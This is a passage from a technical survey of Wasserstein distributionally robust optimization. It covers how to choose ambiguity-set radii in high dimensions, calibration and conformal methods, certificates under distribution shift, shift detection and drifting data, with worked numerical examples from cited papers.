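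The guarantee covers Lipschitz losses of the form f(Ux), which depend on the data through k linear features. Nietert and colleagues show that the developer can use an ordinary Wasserstein ball with a radius ρ of about S_k(P, P_n), although P itself may lie far outside it. The projected sample can be turned into the projected P by moving points an average distance of at most ρ. Moving the original samples by the same amounts, only along the k directions of U, produces a distribution R within ρ of P_n. The features have the same distribution under R and P, so the average of f(Ux) is also the same. Since R is in the ball, the worst-case average loss over the ball is at least the true average loss. The model that DRO picks then has a true loss that exceeds the best achievable by at most about ρ times the Lipschitz constant of the best model's loss.

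Earlier results of this kind covered only k = 1 or relied on conditions like Gao's transportation inequality, which Nietert and colleagues consider hard to verify. Their condition is easy to check, but large networks usually don't meet it. If a network's first layer depends on all d directions, k equals d and the rate is slow again.

**Gaussian smoothing.** *Limit Distribution Theory for the Smooth 1-Wasserstein Distance with Applications* (Sadhu, Goldfeld and Kato, 2021) adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of two distributions before measuring the Wasserstein distance between them. The sampling error then shrinks as n^(−1/2) in any dimension, up to a logarithmic factor. The guarantee stays tight only for losses obtained by averaging a Lipschitz function over such noise. A developer can obtain such a loss by adding noise to each input before the model processes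 it.

Here too the difficulty is the constant, which grows as σ^(1 − d/2). For d = 100 and σ = 0.1, it is 10^49. Sadhu and colleagues show that a suitable intrinsic dimension can replace d, but even if that dimension is 20, the constant is 10^9, and n would have to exceed 10^18 to cancel it. More noise reduces the constant but blurs the data. A developer can keep a guarantee for any Lipschitz loss by adding 2σ√d to the radius, because smoothing changes the Wasserstein distance by at most that much. For d = 100 and σ = 1, the addition is 20, twice the diameter of the unit cube.

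**Maximum mean discrepancy.** This distance uses a kernel K(x, x′), a measure of similarity such as exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2h²)). The test functions are weighted sums of kernels centred at different points, and limits of such sums, with a norm of at most 1. If K never exceeds 1, a direct calculation shows that the average squared distance between P and P_n is

(E[K(X, X)] − E[K(X, X′)]) / n ≤ 1/n,

where X and X′ are independent draws from P. One sample can change the distance by at most 2/n, so with 95 per cent probability it is below 3.45/√n. For a million samples, a ball of radius 0.0035 therefore contains P in any number of dimensions, with no hidden constant.

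The dimension and the roughness of the loss now affect the norm instead. The certificate is the average loss on the sample plus ρ times the norm of the loss. With the kernel above, every function of finite norm is infinitely differentiable, which excludes error counts and the losses of ReLU networks. Even for a smooth loss, the norm can be enormous, because it grows roughly as exp(h²ω²/4) when the loss oscillates with frequency ω. A model that reacts sharply to small changes in its input therefore gets a certificate too large to be useful.

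### Sets built from known structure

If the coordinates fall into independent groups, a developer can estimate each group's distribution separately. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Comparing structured ambiguity sets for stochastic optimization*, centre the ambiguity set at the product of the groups' empirical distributions, which includes every combination of the groups' observed values. If the largest group has dimension m ≥ 3, the radius then shrinks as n^(−1/m).

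This is consistent with the volume argument, because combining c independent groups of coordinates from different samples turns n samples into n^c combinations. With 100 coordinates in 25 independent groups of four, a million samples give 10^150 combinations. For a uniform P, the volume argument then requires a distance of 0.08 instead of 2.15.

Computing with 10^150 points is impossible in general. Chaouach and colleagues compare two sets of distributions. The first contains only distributions whose groups are independent. The worst case then splits into a small problem for each group, but only if the loss is a sum or product of terms that each depend on one group. The second set limits how far each group may move but allows the groups to become dependent. It handles many more losses but requires listing all the combinations. In an example with drones, they used 18 samples to compute a guaranteed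 lower bound on the probability that at least one drone reaches a target. Over 30 repetitions, the bound from the second set was usually above the required threshold, while the bound from an ordinary Wasserstein ball rarely was.

*Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) divides the data space into regions and gives the adversary a separate transport budget for the probability that starts in each, without assuming independence. With a single budget, the adversary can use all of it in the one region that affects the decision, although sampling error is usually spread over all the regions.

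They tested the idea on the placement of two fire stations in a rectangular city, each serving its own district. In 100 trials with 100 samples each, they sized both the ordinary ball and the set with local budgets to contain the true distribution with 70 per cent confidence. The ball had a radius of 0.319, and the three regions had budgets of 0.100, 0.195 and 0.109. The local budgets led to a lower true cost than the ball in 93 per cent of trials for one station and 68 per cent for the other.

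The calibration relied on knowing that incidents followed a mixture of three given distributions, with each weight within 0.1 of one third. Papagoudis and Boskos leave finite-sample guarantees to future work. If those guarantees require the set to contain P, they would still have the slow rate, because the local budgets add up to a total transport cost that must then be at least W(P, P_n). In the fire-station example the total is 0.404, more than the radius of the ordinary ball. The gain comes from limiting where the adversary can use the budget, so it depends on the decision being sensitive to only part of the space.

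### Inputs that leave the surface

The main objection to relying on intrinsic dimension is that it describes only the sampled data. An attacker who alters pixels can move an image in any of the 1,000 directions, and a second hospital's scanner may add a pattern that no scan from the first hospital contained. Either change can move images off the surface where the samples lie.

Defenders can reply that the certificate does not require a shifted distribution Q to stay on the surface. The surface affects only the sampling error, W(P, P_n). The ball extends in every direction of the full space, so it includes distributions that lie a short distance off the surface. By the triangle inequality, a developer can add an allowance for shift to the smaller radius, and the certificate then covers any Q within that allowance of P, on or off the surface.

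This reply is correct for an ordinary Wasserstein ball, but the allowance may have to be large. A change of 0.01 in each of 1,000 coordinates moves a data point by 0.32, more than the 0.21 in the 10-dimensional cube example. The Lipschitz constant must also be valid for points off the surface. A model can be nearly flat along the surface and very steep across it, and the samples would not reveal this because they all lie on the surface.

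The reply fails if the developer builds the structure into the ambiguity set. A set that contains only distributions on the surface excludes every Q that puts any probability off the surface, however large the radius. A set that contains only distributions with independent groups excludes the case where a gust of wind pushes all the drones the same way, even if each drone moves only slightly.

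## Choosing the radius from data

The radii derived so far depend on quantities that a developer rarely knows, such as the tails of P, the complexity of the model family or the intrinsic dimension of the data. Meng, Cory-Wright and Wiesemann (2026) note in *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that in most applications, practitioners choose the radius by cross-validation, not from a concentration inequality. Radii tuned this way can be far smaller than coverage requires and still work well on small problems. But the developer can state a confidence level for the resulting certificate only after checking it on data not used for tuning.

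### Tuning for low loss or for reliability

A developer can tune the radius to get the model with the lowest true loss, or to get a certificate that exceeds the true loss with probability at least 1 − η. These aims can lead to different radii. In an extreme case that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out, a seller orders stock and the model puts no limits on demand. The loss then has the same Lipschitz constant L for every order quantity, so DRO adds ρL to each loss and recommends the same order at every radius. Changing ρ therefore has no effect on the true loss, but it still affects the certificate's reliability.

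The simplest way to tune for low loss is the holdout method:

1. Split the n samples into a training part, say 80 per cent, and a validation part.
2. Solve the DRO problem on the training part once for each candidate radius.
3. Compute each resulting model's average loss on the validation part.
4. Keep the radius with the lowest validation loss, and report the model and certificate computed from the training part.

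This leaves a fifth of the data out of the final model. In k-fold cross-validation, every sample serves for both training and validation:

1. Split the samples into k equal parts.
2. Run the holdout method k times, with a different part as the validation set each time.
3. Average the k radii it selects.
4. Solve the DRO problem on all n samples with the average radius, and report that model and certificate.

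To tune for reliability, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new samples by resampling the old one:

1. Draw n points from the sample with replacement. About 37 per cent of the original points will be missing from this resample, and they form a validation set.
2. For each candidate radius, solve the DRO problem on the resample and check whether the certificate is above the model's average loss on the validation set.
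3. Repeat this for many resamples.
4. Choose the smallest radius at which the certificate passes the check in at least a fraction 1 − η of the resamples.
5. Solve the DRO problem on the original sample with that radius.

### Ten assets

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested all three methods on a simulated market with ten assets. Each asset's yearly return was the sum of a normal shock common to all assets and a normal term specific to that asset. Mean returns ran from 3 to 30 per cent, and assets with higher means carried more risk. The investor wanted to minimise the average loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20 per cent of losses. Because the experimenters had chosen P, they could compute any portfolio's true loss.

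They first varied the radius, using 200 simulated samples each of 30, 300 and 3,000 returns. As the radius grew, the true loss fell up to a critical radius and then rose. (At very large radii, DRO splits the money equally between the assets.) The certificate's reliability increased with the radius, climbing steeply towards 1 near the same critical radius. This pattern appeared in all their simulations, though they could not prove that it always holds. A developer who tunes the radius for the lowest loss will therefore tend to choose one near the point where the certificate is only starting to become reliable.

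In the next experiment, the holdout method and five-fold cross-validation selected from 28 radii between 0 and 0.9. The resulting portfolios tended to have lower true losses than those from either ordinary training or DRO with an ambiguity set based on the linear-convex-ordering test. Cross-validation required five times as much computation as the holdout method and improved the true loss only slightly, but it made the certificates considerably more reliable.

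For the bootstrap, they used 50 resamples and set reliability targets of 90 and 75 per cent. The certificates' reliability noticeably exceeded both targets, perhaps because the resamples overlap and so are not independent. For comparison, they also certified the portfolio from ordinary training by adding a constant, chosen with the bootstrap, to its sample loss. The reliability of this simpler certificate closely matched the targets, so certifying one portfolio reliably did not require an ambiguity set. The advantage of DRO in these experiments was that its portfolios tended to lose less.

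The chosen radius shrank roughly as 1/√n regardless of the method used to choose it, whereas the coverage radius for ten assets shrinks as n^(−1/10). Going from 30 to 3,000 samples therefore divides the chosen radius by about 10 but the coverage radius by only 1.6. The largest radius on the grid was 0.9, so a tuned radius that started within the grid at 30 samples would be at most about 0.09 at 3,000. By the volume argument, any 3,000 samples lie at least 0.27 from this P in the distance the experiments used. The tuned balls must therefore not have contained P at that sample size, but the certificates still met their targets.

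This is good evidence that coverage is unnecessary for a problem of this kind. But the model here is only ten portfolio weights, and the loss is piecewise linear in the returns. This family of losses is simple enough for the 1/√n radii to apply, so the experiment does not show that tuning would do as well for a large network.

### Regression with many unknowns

Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions*, study how to choose the radius when d is large. They consider linear regression and let n and d grow together in a fixed ratio, so the developer never has many more samples than unknowns. They assume that the output is a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and that the inputs are Gaussian and uncorrelated, with equal variances.

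Under these assumptions, the squared distance between the DRO estimate and the true parameters converges to a fixed number as n and d grow. One can find this number by solving an optimization problem with at most four unknowns, however large d is. A developer can solve this problem for a range of radii and choose the radius with the smallest error without training a model for each one. In simulations, this radius agreed with the one chosen by cross-validation.

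One can work out a simple case by hand. Take a ball in W₂, and let the adversary change the inputs but not the outputs. The worst-case squared loss is then

(s + ρ‖θ‖)²,

where s is the root-mean-square error on the sample. DRO's estimates coincide with those of ridge regression, which adds a multiple of ‖θ‖² to the average squared error, so the known limit formulas for ridge regression apply. Suppose that there are twice as many samples as unknowns, that the inputs and the noise have variance 1, and that the true parameter vector has length 1. Ordinary least squares, with ρ = 0, has a squared estimation error of 1, no better than setting every parameter to 0. The best radius is about 0.46, which reduces the error to 0.41.

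Doubling both n and d leaves this radius at 0.46, because it depends only on d/n and the signal-to-noise ratio. It is still far smaller than coverage requires: with d = 1,000 and n = 2,000, a ball would need a radius of more than 40 to contain the true distribution of the inputs.

Choosing the radius that minimizes the true loss can leave the certificate unreliable. At that radius, the average squared loss on the sample is about 0.71, while the true loss and the certificate are both 1.41. The formulas show that the true loss and the certificate are exactly equal in the limit. In any actual sample, random variation determines which is larger, so the certificate fails roughly half the time. A slightly larger radius would make it reliable while barely changing the true loss, which is nearly flat around its minimum.

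These results concern high dimensions but rely on a linear model and uncorrelated Gaussian inputs. The pixels of a scan are strongly correlated, and a network's output is not linear in them. In the ridge example, the developer must also know or estimate the noise level and the length of the true parameter vector.

### Tuning without repeated solves

Cross-validation with five folds and 28 radii requires 140 DRO solutions, each of which may be hard to compute. Meng and colleagues avoid most of this work by computing only two decisions. One minimises the average loss on the sample, as DRO does at radius 0. The other minimises the loss at the single worst outcome, as DRO does at a very large radius. They then try mixtures,

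(1 − λ) × the sample-based decision + λ × the worst-case decision,

and use cross-validation to choose λ between 0 and 1. Because the worst-case decision does not depend on the sample, five-fold tuning takes one worst-case problem and six ordinary ones.

Wasserstein DRO reduced out-of-sample loss compared with ordinary training. The heuristic achieved 85 to 110 per cent of that reduction on a stock-ordering problem with several products, and 45 to 70 per cent on an appointment-scheduling problem. A figure above 100 per cent means the heuristic did better than DRO.

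The method requires the loss to be convex in the decision and the set of permitted decisions to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted decisions is also permitted. Large networks have losses that are not convex in their parameters, and averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one. Tuning λ also yields a decision without a certificate, so a developer who wants one still has to choose a radius and compute the worst case.

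### Learning the radius

Several methods from 2026 use a predictive model to shape the ambiguity set and then calibrate its size on further data. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) starts with a model that predicts a distribution for a single number, such as the length of a power cut. The method measures how often held-out outcomes fall below each of the model's percentiles. If 20 per cent of outcomes fall below the 10th percentile, it moves the 20th percentile down to where the 10th was. It applies the same correction to every distribution in the ball, which changes the ball's shape as well as its centre.

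In their simulations, they choose the radius by testing the certificate directly. They divide 500 validation outcomes into 50 batches of ten, solve the DRO problem at each candidate radius, and choose the smallest radius at which the certificate is at least as high as the average loss in 90 per cent of the batches. They then measure the reliability on another 500 outcomes that were not used to choose the radius.

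They ran 100 repetitions in each of four settings where the original model was wrong, using 100 to 6,400 outcomes to correct it. The corrected sets generally led to better decisions as the number of outcomes grew. Retraining the original model did about as well when the error was a simple shift in the outcomes and data were plentiful. The correction helped most when outcomes had an 8 per cent chance of falling in an upper group that the original bell-shaped model could not represent.

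Zhou and colleagues warn that a certificate can exceed the batch averages even when it is below the true average loss or the ball does not contain P. This matters for rare harms. A disaster that occurs in one outcome in 100 is absent from 90 per cent of batches of ten, so a certificate that leaves it out completely can pass. Fifty batches also give only a rough estimate. A certificate that would exceed 85 per cent of batch averages in the long run has a 22 per cent chance of exceeding at least 45 out of 50, and searching over several radii creates several chances for this mistake.

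Zhou and colleagues also derive a radius that does guarantee coverage, provided the developer has a valid bound on the error of the percentile correction. Part of this radius accounts for representing the model's prediction by a finite number of scenarios. For outcomes between 0 and 1, a thousand scenarios and 90 per cent confidence, that part is only 0.043. However, the outcome has one dimension, and they leave outcomes with several dimensions to future work.

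Guo, who also proposed learning the centre of the ball, sets out what a learned radius must satisfy to guarantee coverage. The ideal rule looks at the available information about a problem, such as the sample size and recent volatility, and returns the smallest radius that contains P with probability 1 − η given that information. No valid rule of this kind can return a smaller one. Since the ideal rule is unknown, Guo trains a model to predict the radius and corrects it by split conformal calibration. In its standard form, this method works as follows:

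1. Collect K problems of the same kind for which P is known, for example from simulations, and which played no part in training the radius model.
2. For each problem, subtract the predicted radius from the actual distance between P and the centre of the ball.
3. Sort the K differences and take the one in position (1 − η)(K + 1), rounded up. With K = 99 and η = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest.
4. Add this difference to the predicted radius for the new problem.

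If the new problem is exchangeable with the K others, meaning that their order carries no information, the ball contains P with probability at least 1 − η, averaged over problems. But calibration measures the necessary distance without reducing it, so a ball around P_n still needs a large radius in high dimensions. To get a smaller radius, the developer has to calibrate for whether the certificate exceeds the true loss, which Guo treats as a separate, task-specific goal.

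*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) uses real data on 20 American stocks. A small transformer predicts seven scenarios for the next day's returns, and a second model predicts the radius. Guo trained both models on 1,129 days, chose settings on another 410 and tested on the following 515. The table compares the learned radius with two alternatives. A higher Sharpe ratio means more return relative to risk.

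| Radius | Average radius | Annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every day, chosen on validation data | 35.4 | 27.5% | 1.34 |
| Learned, different each day | 24.3 | 26.3% | 1.30 |
| Learned without the calibration term in training | 1.0 | −10.6% | −0.32 |

The learned radius was about a third smaller than the fixed one and rose in volatile periods, but it did not improve the overall return. It was trained to exceed the forecast error on 90 per cent of days, but did so on only 76 per cent of test days. Even 90 per cent would not have been coverage in the DRO sense, because the check compares the radius with the error on a single day's returns rather than with the distance to the distribution they came from.

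Guo suggests split conformal calibration for users who need the 90 per cent to be guaranteed. But stock returns on successive days are not exchangeable, so the ordinary version would not guarantee it. There are variants for data that change over time, but Guo notes that they give different guarantees.

### A separate calibration sample

Choosing a radius after looking at the data can invalidate a certificate's stated confidence. The chi-square radii, for example, assume that the user fixes the loss in advance, but tuning selects both the model and the radius based on their results on the sample. The selected radius's validation loss is also too low on average, for the same reason that the best of many models that guess at random can look good on 20 scans. The bootstrap estimates how often certificates fail, but its estimate comes from the same n points and has no finite-sample guarantee.

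A calibration sample that the developer has not touched repairs this. The developer uses the rest of the data freely, for training and for as much tuning as they like, and then fixes the model. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that with probability at least 1 − η the true loss is at most

average loss on m fresh samples + √(ln(1/η) / (2m)).

With 10,000 fresh scans and η = 0.05, the margin is 0.012. It does not depend on the number of pixels or parameters, and it remains valid even if no disaster appears among the scans. The developer can also evaluate 28 models on these scans, one for each candidate radius, and choose among them afterwards. Replacing η with η/28 makes all 28 bounds hold simultaneously and raises the margin to 0.018.

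The result can also be expressed as a radius. Suppose the scan model has a loss of 0.10 on its training data and 0.12 on the 10,000 fresh scans, so its true loss is at most 0.132 with 95 per cent confidence. With a Lipschitz constant of 2, the certificate 0.10 + 2ρ reaches 0.132 at ρ = 0.016, so any radius of at least 0.016 gives a certificate that holds with 95 per cent confidence. That confidence comes entirely from the fresh scans, and DRO helps only to the extent that it produced a better model. This method uses 10,000 scans that the developer could otherwise have used for training.

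All of this holds for P, the distribution that produced the samples. If every scan comes from the first hospital, each method in this section gives the same radius whether the second hospital uses an identical scanner or a very different one. More scans from the first hospital reduce sampling error, so the tuned radius generally shrinks and allows for less distribution shift.

Tuning can account for a shift only if some of the data come from Q. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the outcomes had shifted since the model was trained, and their method could correct for this because the calibration and validation outcomes came from the new distribution. A developer with 10,000 labelled scans from the second hospital could apply Hoeffding's inequality to them without knowing how far Q lies from P. Such data often do not exist before deployment, and in that case the developer has to set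 the allowance for shift by some means other than tuning.

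## Whether deployment data fall inside the set

Data from P cannot determine how much distribution shift to allow for, however a developer tunes the radius. Some researchers treat this allowance as a design requirement, like the load rating engineers give a bridge before they know which lorries will cross it. A developer can state how large a shift the model must tolerate and certify it against every distribution within that distance. Others reply that nobody can say how large a shift a deployed AI system needs to tolerate.

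The budget view is most reasonable in cases like the scan model. Suppose that tests on 10,000 fresh scans from the first hospital have already bounded the model's true loss under P at 0.132, so the whole radius is available for shift. Each scan has 100 pixels, and the manufacturer guarantees that no two scanners differ by more than 0.005 of the full range at any pixel. Changing the scanner then moves a scan by at most √100 × 0.005 = 0.05. With a Lipschitz constant of 2, the loss on the same patients with any other scanner is at most 0.132 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.232.

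That tolerance does not limit how patients differ between hospitals, and a general-purpose language model has no equivalent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists what can change after release: prompts, users, retrieved documents, the model itself when the developer updates it, and the ways people try to misuse it. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes replacing the abstract ball with a set of specific changes the modeller expects in the task. This makes the budget easier to discuss, but someone still has to foresee the changes.

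### A certificate for a stated shift

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, give a certificate in which the radius covers only shift. The developer either chooses ρ by design or estimates it with a stated confidence. Write P_X and Q_X for the distributions of the inputs alone, without their labels. The certificate assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs may change but the probability of each label given the input may not. If W(P_X, Q_X) is at most ρ, the claimed bound is

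E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + ρ · L_ℓ · L_f,

where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the model's output with respect to its input, and L_ℓ is that of the loss with respect to the output.

The worked example has a single input x between 0 and 1, a label y of +1 or −1, and the model f(x) = wx + b. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), so L_ℓ is 1, and L_f is |w|. The developer has labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. In one dimension, the optimal transport plan pairs the inputs of the two samples in order of size. The inputs from P are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and those from Q are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The paired inputs differ by 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the distance, which is their average, is 0.125. With w = 2, the shift adds at most 0.25 to the average loss.

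Gokavarapu and colleagues point out that this calculation covers only the two samples. A bound for P and Q themselves requires an upper confidence limit on W(P_X, Q_X).

The general proof also has a gap, because it compares the average loss at two inputs x and x′ but uses the labels that occur at x for both. Covariate shift does not justify this, since the labels at x′ may differ. Suppose that at both hospitals every input below ½ has the label +1 and every input above ½ has the label −1. P is uniform on the lower half, Q is uniform on the upper half, and the model always outputs 1. The model's slope is 0, so the certificate's bound on the loss under Q equals the loss under P, which is 0, but the true loss under Q is 2.

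One fix is to assume that each input keeps its label when it moves, as the worked example does. This is reasonable for a change of scanner, since a slightly brighter image shows the same disease, but not when the second hospital has different patients. Another is to assume that the probability of the label +1 changes by at most K per unit distance. If the losses for the two labels also never differ by more than M, the bound holds with L_ℓ·L_f + KM in place of L_ℓ·L_f. The developer then has to know K, which is a property of the world and cannot be computed from the model.

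### When the relation of outcomes to inputs changes

The covariate shift assumption often fails for tables of personal or economic data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined 169 pairs of populations in which a model trained on one lost more than eight percentage points of accuracy on the other. In 87 per cent of the pairs, more than half of the loss came from a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

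One of Liu and colleagues' models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000. It was right for 81.7 per cent of people in California, where it was trained, but for only 71.4 per cent in Puerto Rico. When they added a variable for how well each person speaks English, the gap fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. The relation between the inputs and income had appeared to change largely because the data left out English ability. No ball around the Californian inputs would have revealed the missing variable. They also found that the results of DRO methods varied widely with their settings, and that a small validation set from the new population helped a great deal.

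The assumption is more plausible for images than for tabular data. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues analysed 7,650 pairs of populations in tabular data and again found that changes in the relation between inputs and labels were a more common problem than changes in the inputs. In computer vision, they write, the input usually contains everything needed to predict the label, and changes in the inputs dominate.

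Past shifts may help in deciding how much to allow for changes that nobody can observe in advance. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) used data from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites in total. They predicted each site's result from another site's data. Prediction intervals that corrected for differences in age, gender, education and similar variables still missed the true result too often, so covariate shift did not explain the differences between sites.

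But the observed shift did indicate how large the unobserved one was likely to be. Jin and colleagues measured both in standard deviations. The observed shift was the typical difference in the variables' averages, and the unobserved shift was how far the average outcome moved after accounting for those variables. The observed shift was usually at least as large as the unobserved one. So if the participants at two sites differ by about 0.2 standard deviations in the observed variables, 0.2 is a plausible limit for the unobserved shift. Intervals based on this rule were reliable and much shorter than worst-case intervals.

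Jin and colleagues restrict the finding to settings like theirs, where laboratories tried to copy one another and differed in many small, accidental ways. It would not apply if one site recruited students and the next recruited only middle-aged people, and it does not cover shifts that someone causes on purpose.

### Measuring the shift from samples

In high dimensions, a developer cannot check the budget by measuring the distance between the training sample and a sample of deployment inputs, for the same reason that coverage fails. Take two samples of a million points each, both from the uniform distribution on the 100-dimensional cube. By the volume argument, a point in the second sample lies on average at least 2.15 from the nearest point in the first, so the samples are at least about 2.15 apart even though their distributions are identical.

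An upper limit on W(P, Q) is even worse, because the developer has to use the triangle inequality and add the distance between the two samples to the distance of each sample from its own distribution. The total is at least 6.45 even when P and Q are the same, while two random points in the cube are typically only 4.1 apart.

The raw distance also changes little when the data really shift. Suppose the second scanner raises all 100 pixel values by 0.01, which moves every scan by 0.1. A shift of that size could add 0.20 to the scan model's loss. But the distance between the samples rises by no more than about 0.0025, because the shift is nearly at right angles to most of the much longer moves in the transport plan.

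A test on a well-chosen feature detects the same shift easily. One such feature is the sum of the pixel values, divided by 10, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The new scanner raises the average of this feature by exactly 0.1. With only 10,000 scans from each hospital, that increase is about 24 standard errors.

By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, this difference is a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance. Allowing for sampling error, the shift is at least about 0.09, so a budget of 0.05 is too small. Feature tests like this one can show that a budget is too small but not that it is large enough, because the scans might still differ in a feature that nobody tested.

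Much therefore depends on the choice of features. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of detecting shift and found that statistical tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier worked best. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) applies several tests for shift to a language model that chooses among options. One measures how far the model's internal vector for each input lies from its nearest neighbours in a reference pool, and another compares the model's last 50 choices with their usual frequencies. It sets the alarm levels so that at most 5 per cent of streams without a shift cause an alarm.

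Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe a trade-off in fixing the feature beforehand. A narrow feature is sensitive to the shift the developer expects but may miss others, while a broad one reacts to more kinds of shift but more slowly. Their monitor revises the feature as data arrive:

1. Using only past observations, choose a function f that should be larger after the suspected shift than before it.
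2. When the next observation arrives, compute the return r, which is the value of f on it minus the average of f over m calibration points from before deployment.
3. Update the monitor's wealth from M to (1 + M)(1 + λr), where λ is the size of the bet and M starts at 0.
4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α.

With no shift, the returns average about 0 and the wealth grows by about 1 per step. For α = 0.001, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 observations, in the limit of a large calibration set. If a shift makes λr equal to 0.05 at every step, the wealth reaches 1,000 after about 80 observations. In the experiments, 30 calibration points were enough to control false alarms. Adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones on three real streams of text or images, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes.

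Real prompts shift considerably. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared samples of 1,000 prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They measured shift with MAUVE, a score based on how often prompts fall into different clusters of meaning, where lower values mean more shift. The score averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between regions. They also fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one group's prompts and tested them on another's. Judged by GPT-4o, these models lost an average of 73 per cent of comparisons with copies fine-tuned on the group used for testing.

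This is evidence of large shifts, but it does not give a budget, because no formula converts a MAUVE score into a Wasserstein radius, and a model that loses to a better-adapted copy may still give acceptable answers. A developer can instead track the loss directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does this with a small number of human labels, supplemented by another model's predictions. In one test, the stream began with medical questions and gradually included questions from another field. This kind of monitor does not respond to harmless shifts, but it can raise an alarm only after the loss has started to rise.

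### Data that drift

Sometimes the shift is gradual, and old data are less relevant than new. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann, 2026) studies a decision-maker who has one observation from each past period and must choose for the next. The paper assumes a known limit on how far each past distribution lies from the next one. In the simplest case, the distribution moves by at most v per period, so an observation of age a comes from a distribution within av of the target.

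They centre a Wasserstein ball at a weighted empirical distribution that gives recent observations more weight. Two quantities determine the guarantee. The effective sample size n_eff is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, and equals n when all the weights are equal. The average drift D is the weighted average of the limits av. For bounded data, the ball misses the next distribution with probability at most

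exp(−c · n_eff · (ρ − D)²)

for some constant c. When d exceeds 2, this requires ρ to exceed D by at least a constant times n_eff^(−1/d).

Including older observations raises n_eff but also D. The best weights for this bound are proportional to ρ/v − a while that is positive, and 0 afterwards. With ρ = 0.05 and v = 0.001, the 49 most recent observations get positive weights. Together they are equivalent to about 37 equally weighted observations, and their weighted average drift is 0.017. Keehan and colleagues prove that, for a range of drift patterns, suitably tuned triangular weights like these achieve at least 98 per cent of the best possible exponent.

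An alternative from earlier work is to draw a separate ball around each observation, wide enough to allow for its age, and keep only the distributions that lie in every ball. Keehan and colleagues give two reasons why this fails even without drift. One is that each ball is based on a single observation, so its radius does not shrink as more observations arrive. If every observation is the same point, the intersection is still a ball of positive radius.

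The second reason concerns high dimensions. Let P be uniform on a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and measure distance with W₂. The squared distance from P to a point mass at an observation x is

d/(d + 2) + ‖x‖²,

while the squared distance from x to the centre of the ball is only ‖x‖². Every set around an observation that is wide enough to contain P therefore also contains the distribution with all its probability at the centre. So does their intersection, however many observations there are. For d = 100, that distribution lies 0.99 from P, almost the full radius of the data space.

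The weighted ball avoids this failure but not the slow rate, and Keehan and colleagues say that their bound is subject to the curse of dimensionality. Any weighting of 49 points lies at least 2.37 from the uniform distribution on the 100-dimensional cube, so a ball of radius 0.05 centred on such a weighting could not contain that distribution. For small drift, their bound on the necessary radius scales as v^(2/(3d)) when d exceeds 2. If d is 100, reducing the drift a thousandfold lowers the bound by less than 5 per cent.

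In practice, both the radius and the drift limit are chosen by past performance. In simulations of a seller with ten products and moderate or strong drift, the method's costs were about 11 to 15 per cent lower than those of exponential smoothing, which also favours recent data but has no ambiguity set. With one product and very little drift, weighting all observations equally did best. The method helps with decisions when the future drifts much as the past did, but a long record of slow drift does not rule out a sudden jump.

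### Users who choose the input

A fixed budget suits accidental shifts better than deliberate attacks. Suppose that attackers replace a share s of the scans with their own, typically 4.1 away from the originals. This shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of 4.1s, so a budget of 0.05 covers attacks on about 1.2 per cent of the traffic. Even if every attack succeeds, the average loss rises by at most 0.012, and the certificate remains correct. But a small rise in average loss is not reassuring if a single success does serious harm, for instance if one user in a hundred can get instructions for a weapon.

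The distribution of the attacker's own queries puts all its probability on the worst input. In the 100-dimensional cube, the distance from P to any single point is at least about 2.9, which is far larger than any useful budget.

Gokavarapu and colleagues point out that random testing can easily miss a rare failure, so it is no substitute for a robustness guarantee. If a model fails on one input in a million, 100,000 random tests will find no failures about 90 per cent of the time. The model is almost perfectly safe for ordinary users, but an attacker who finds the inputs that cause failure can make it fail every time.

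A developer could try to enforce the budget by rejecting any input more than a distance r from the nearest sample. The loss on any accepted input would then be at most the largest loss on the sample plus rL. The average loss on the sample is not enough, because the attacker can repeatedly choose inputs from the worst region. This may work in low dimensions, but in the 100-dimensional cube with a million samples, a filter with r = 2.0 would reject at least 99.97 per cent of genuine inputs.

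### Agents that change what they see next

An AI agent acts over many steps, and its actions affect its later inputs. For example, if it writes a faulty file, it may read that file an hour later. The deployment distribution Q therefore depends on the model, so the developer cannot fix Q first and then certify the model against it.

Small shifts can also build up. Suppose that each step adds a new shift of up to v and passes on the existing shift multiplied by κ. After t steps the total can reach

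v(1 + κ + κ² + … + κ^(t−1)).

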